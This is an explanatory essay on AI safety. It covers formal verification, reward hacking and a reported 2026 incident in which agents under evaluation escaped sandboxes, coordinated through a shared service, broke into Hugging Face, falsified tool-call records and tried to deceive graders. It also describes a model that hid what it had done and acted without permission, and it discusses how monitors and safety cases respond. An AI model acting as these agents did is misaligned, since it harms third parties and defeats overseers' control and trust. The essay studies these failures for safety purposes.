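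Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of engineers the same faulty robot and only one group an explanation. After both groups had repaired the robot, the researchers would count crashes in conditions that neither group had seen. The repair test that Rachum and colleagues propose comes close to this, but none of the experiments above makes the full comparison.

### Guaranteed safe AI

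If understanding a policy is so difficult, developers could try to understand the environment and the safety requirement instead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
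- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

For the warehouse robot, the world model would describe how slippery the floor is and how people might move. The specification might allow at most one collision in a million runs. The verifier would have to show that the robot meets this limit under every condition the model allows. The robust shields described earlier already have all three parts, but only for small environments. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which created a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

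Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better. The comparison supports the value of theory in general, but doesn't show that a comparable theory exists for trained policies.

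The proposal does not require a readable policy, though interpretability could strengthen some of the evidence. Suppose a robot has two separate systems for detecting people, and each misses one person in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only one time in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability might support similar calculations for a single network by separating it into components. This remains a suggestion, and the calculation would be wrong if the components' failures were not independent. If both fail in poor light, for example, the true risk could be close to one in 1,000.

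### The dispute over formal verification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on fully specified rules and symbols, which rarely describe the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, developers would struggle to get models and data on starting conditions that are accurate enough for a proof about the real world. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

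One proponent replied that most of Dickson's specific points were right but did not justify his conclusion. The proponent accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which could make proofs easier to produce. The proponent also expected more powerful adversaries to make proofs more necessary. This answers the objection about the work of producing proofs better than the objection about the world model, because faster proving would not reveal facts missing from the model, such as spilled oil.

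Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer to the second problem. Their world model need not predict exactly what will happen, and where feasible it should allow for more than could really occur. This makes the system more cautious, like the robot that had to slow down beside shelves in case someone stepped out. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, where the owner can also fence off aisles and control who enters. It is much harder to make a useful model of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect, or to define "harm" for it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but cite theoretical proposals for doing so.

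In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours pursuing several approaches at once, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can achieve. Even fairly small policies are still hard to verify over long runs with current tools, which supports his caution.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives an example in which understanding a network leads directly to a proof. An automated tool analyzes a network that has learned to add numbers and writes a Python program that implements the learned algorithm. The researchers then translate the program into Dafny, a language for formal verification, and prove that it adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

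The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the program, so developers would have to run the program instead of the network or prove that the two always agree. Addition also has an exact definition, so it is clear what the proof has to establish. For a warehouse robot, the developers would first have to define safe behaviour around people, and extracting the robot's algorithm would not provide that definition.

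## Do the same problems arise in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

The policy of a language-model agent is a neural network that first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results they can check. Its weights are as hard to interpret as those of a warehouse robot's network, and it can also earn a high score for the wrong behaviour. Safe behaviour is even harder to define for a language-model agent because its tasks are more varied. The robot moves goods around one building, while people ask language-model agents to repair software, plan journeys and search company files.

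### The same terms applied to text

| Term | Warehouse robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A distance reading or camera image | The context: instructions, earlier messages and results from tools |
| Action | Go forward or turn | Text, including tool calls that run programs or open web pages |
| Episode | One run to the dock | One attempt at a task |
| Reward | 10 for docking | A score from a grader, such as an automatic test or another model |
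| Hidden state | A crate behind a shelf | The grader's workings, or the contents of a server |

The developer's instructions are part of the context, so the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions.

Suppose the warehouse owner asks an agent to fix a fault in the robot's software, and the grader runs three tests. The agent can earn the full reward either by repairing the fault or by writing code that recognises the three tests and returns the expected answers. If a missing file makes the repair impossible, only cheating earns a reward. Say the agent cheats in 1 attempt in 100 at first, and each round of training doubles the odds of cheating. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, so the agent cheats in 56 per cent of attempts.

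In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes cases from its training runs. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, gained access to the original and copied it exactly. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there. Both agents received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

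A penalty for cheating works only as well as the developer can detect cheating. If the reward is 1 for an undetected cheat, −1 for a detected one and 0 for an honest failure, cheating has a higher expected reward than failing honestly until the grader catches half of all cheats. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers that threshold to 10 per cent, but training will still favour any kind of cheating that the grader always misses. Cheating is also hard to distinguish from legitimate problem-solving, since OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut.

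### Why shields and proofs do not carry over

An exact shield needs a list of unsafe states and a model of the environment small enough for a computer to check state by state. But a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can write about 3 × 10²³ different five-token messages, and the environment model would also have to include how the rest of the world might respond to them.

A model of the internet would have to predict the replies of every server the agent might contact and include software flaws that nobody has found yet. In the incident described below, OpenAI's agents exploited such flaws, so a shield based on what the company knew at the time could have classified some of the decisive actions as harmless.

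Nobody can list all the unsafe states either. Deleting a folder may be what the user asked for, or it may destroy the only copy of somebody's records. The command is the same in both cases, and whether it is safe may depend on facts that are not in the agent's context.

Verifying language-model agents involves the same difficulties, and their networks are much larger, with billions of weights. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world.

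Developers therefore use coarser filters. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, can block a whole class of actions, such as contacting the internet, without judging each one. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, also has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need special permission and can block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them. This review comes with no proof of safety, and the second model may miss the same risks as the agent.

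### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

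METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted it with the safety group Redwood Research. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

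About 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, so a much larger network does not explain the difference in participation. METR calls the research model highly persistent, but could not run it.

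The agents gained access to passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and linked it to the attack the next day.

Broken tasks were an important cause. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Some of the unsolved tasks may just be very difficult. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

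### What the agents were trying to obtain

The first explanation was that the agents were trying to get the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for them, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR instead thinks that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could deceive it. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers for any of their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they developed it within four hours. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer.

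OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they attacked another company to get past the check, because they could not see the grader and guessed wrongly that the check was on. This is an extreme result of partial observability.

Which explanation is right affects what might prevent a repeat. If agents are only looking for answers, a developer can keep solutions out of their reach. If they are trying to deceive the scorer, they will still have a reason to do so when the solutions are hidden, especially if a task is impossible. METR's evidence is stronger on this question because METR traced messages back to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. But both explanations may be correct, since hundreds of agents were working on different parts of the problem.

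OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking. The term fits the cases from training, where cheating earned a reward that changed the weights. But an evaluation measures a model without training it, so the agents' behaviour in July probably reflects a tendency they already had. In that respect it resembles goal misgeneralisation. In training, agents that passed the grader had usually done the task, but on an impossible task they could pass only without doing it.

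### What came from training and what from containment

OpenAI found early signs of the behaviour in training runs from May. On 8 May, an agent received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to break through the restriction and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it.

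The company then reviewed the reasoning recorded during one of the research model's training runs. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training continued. The number of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that should not have it, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps.

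The agents' persistence made matters worse, because an agent that gives up on an impossible task does little harm, and these agents rarely gave up. Those that could reason more were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had made the same general point on 20 July about a long-running model used inside the company, to which OpenAI had paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed.

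These findings support the claim that training reinforced the behaviour. But the model also became more capable during the run, so it may have probed more because it had become better at finding flaws. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the model on the same tasks but reward cheating in only one. METR did not investigate the training, which was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour.

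The failures of containment are easier to establish. OpenAI had let many agents share a service and its credentials, which gave supposedly isolated agents a place to communicate. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. The responders closed one route and rebuilt the service, but the leaders responsible did not grasp the importance of the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

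Instructions also affected how often the models attacked systems outside their task. After the incident, OpenAI gave the models the standard instructions and tool software from its Codex product. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the rate of attacks to less than 1 per cent of its previous level without any change to the models' weights. Even this large a reduction might not be enough at this scale. If it had cut the number of attackers from 700 to 7, those seven could still have shared what they found, and a single agent had started the main message board.

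AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes how many people in AI safety see the incident as a crisis of alignment, while many security specialists see a company that neglected basic precautions. The essay accepts part of both views, arguing that known control methods would have prevented this incident but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. This position fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, because stronger isolation would have stopped these agents without changing what they were trying to do.

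### Written reasoning as an explanation

Much of what we know about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text they wrote before acting. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of models that reason this way.

Unlike a saliency map, a chain of thought is part of the process that leads to the action. Each sentence the model writes joins the context, and the next tokens depend on it. But the network also does much computation between tokens that it never writes down, so the text may omit the real reason for an action or give a reason that had no effect on it.

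A causal intervention can test this. Suppose the agent repairing the robot's software writes, "The grader runs only three tests, so I will return those answers." A researcher can change "only three tests" to "a thousand secret tests" and let the agent continue. If it still returns the three answers, the sentence probably did not affect its decision, but if it starts a real repair, the sentence did. In either case, the agent may also have had reasons it did not write down.

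In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says, the models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive automated graders. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent falsified some records of their tool calls, all in small tests. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Where agents falsified the records of their tool calls, their chain of thought was better evidence than those records.

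METR suggests that the agents may have learned to be unconcerned about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. This would support the common precaution of avoiding such training. If a grader punishes an agent for writing "I will cheat", the agent can avoid the punishment by not cheating or by not writing the sentence, and leaving out the sentence may be easier to learn.

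Some of this evidence is biased because OpenAI searches past reasoning for cheating, which finds only the cases that a model described. A model that cheated without mentioning it could look honest, and a rising count could partly mean that the model had become more open. METR's main sample is less affected because METR selected agents by their use of the message board, regardless of what they wrote about their intentions.

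The amount of text is another difficulty. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. METR therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

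OpenAI now uses an automatic system to monitor the reasoning and actions of its models. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company designed that version after studying the incident, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of attack. The system also depends on models continuing to write down their plans. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

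If the written reasoning becomes less useful, researchers will depend more on probes and interventions inside the network. One recent study looked for "metagaming latents", internal features connected with reasoning about how a task will be monitored or rewarded. According to OpenAI's *Research and releases*, the study's main finding was that this reasoning appears to draw on several overlapping processes. If that is right, a probe for one process could miss the others, and switching one off might not change the behaviour. Even a complete map of these processes would not show whether the model uses its guess about the grader to do the task well or to cheat.

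### Safety cases before training continues

Since nobody can prove such an agent safe, developers have begun to borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as still new. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the argument should be clear enough to check and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

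On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Earlier discussions often concerned the release of a finished model, but in July the agents did their damage before any release. The documentation is a firm proposal, while OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

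The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover three kinds of safeguard:

- Developers should check training tasks for faults, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and keep automatic graders from seeing the chain of thought.
- They should attack their own sandboxes and every service that the model can reach, using versions of the model from the current training run.
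- They should monitor agents live, store transcripts where agents cannot alter them, and pause a run automatically when a serious alert occurs.

Each safeguard addresses something that went wrong in July, but it is hard to show that together they are enough. If agents make 300 independent attempts to escape from a sandbox and all of them fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the escape rate is still 1 per cent. At that rate, a training run with 20,000 attempts would have about 200 escapes. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of them would miss about two, assuming that agents able to escape are no better than others at avoiding the monitor.

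This assumption may be false. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

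Because training keeps changing the policy, the developer also has to repeat the tests during the run and decide in advance which results would stop it. The guidelines also don't cover how a model is used after training, inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the measures might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

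### Pauses, criticism and later changes

By then, OpenAI had already interrupted its training more than once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested safeguards on smaller ones.

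Anthropic also had incidents. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Teams of OpenAI's agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

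It also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, this model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. These failures occurred in ordinary work for users, so an impossible hacking task cannot explain them.

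David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned and argued that the companies need a change of culture as well as new rules. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to get round a rule will usually find a way. METR's report on the incident is cautious, but one of its investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

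There is still little outside control. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include limiting agents' access, working with outside auditors, and starting or resuming a run only when senior leaders accept the risk. The practices are voluntary, and those leaders work for the company that wants the model.

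OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, because it can't yet rely fully on their alignment. This makes training safer but creates a distribution shift, because many of these agents will use the live internet after release. Their developers will have to predict how they will act there from their behaviour in a sealed environment.
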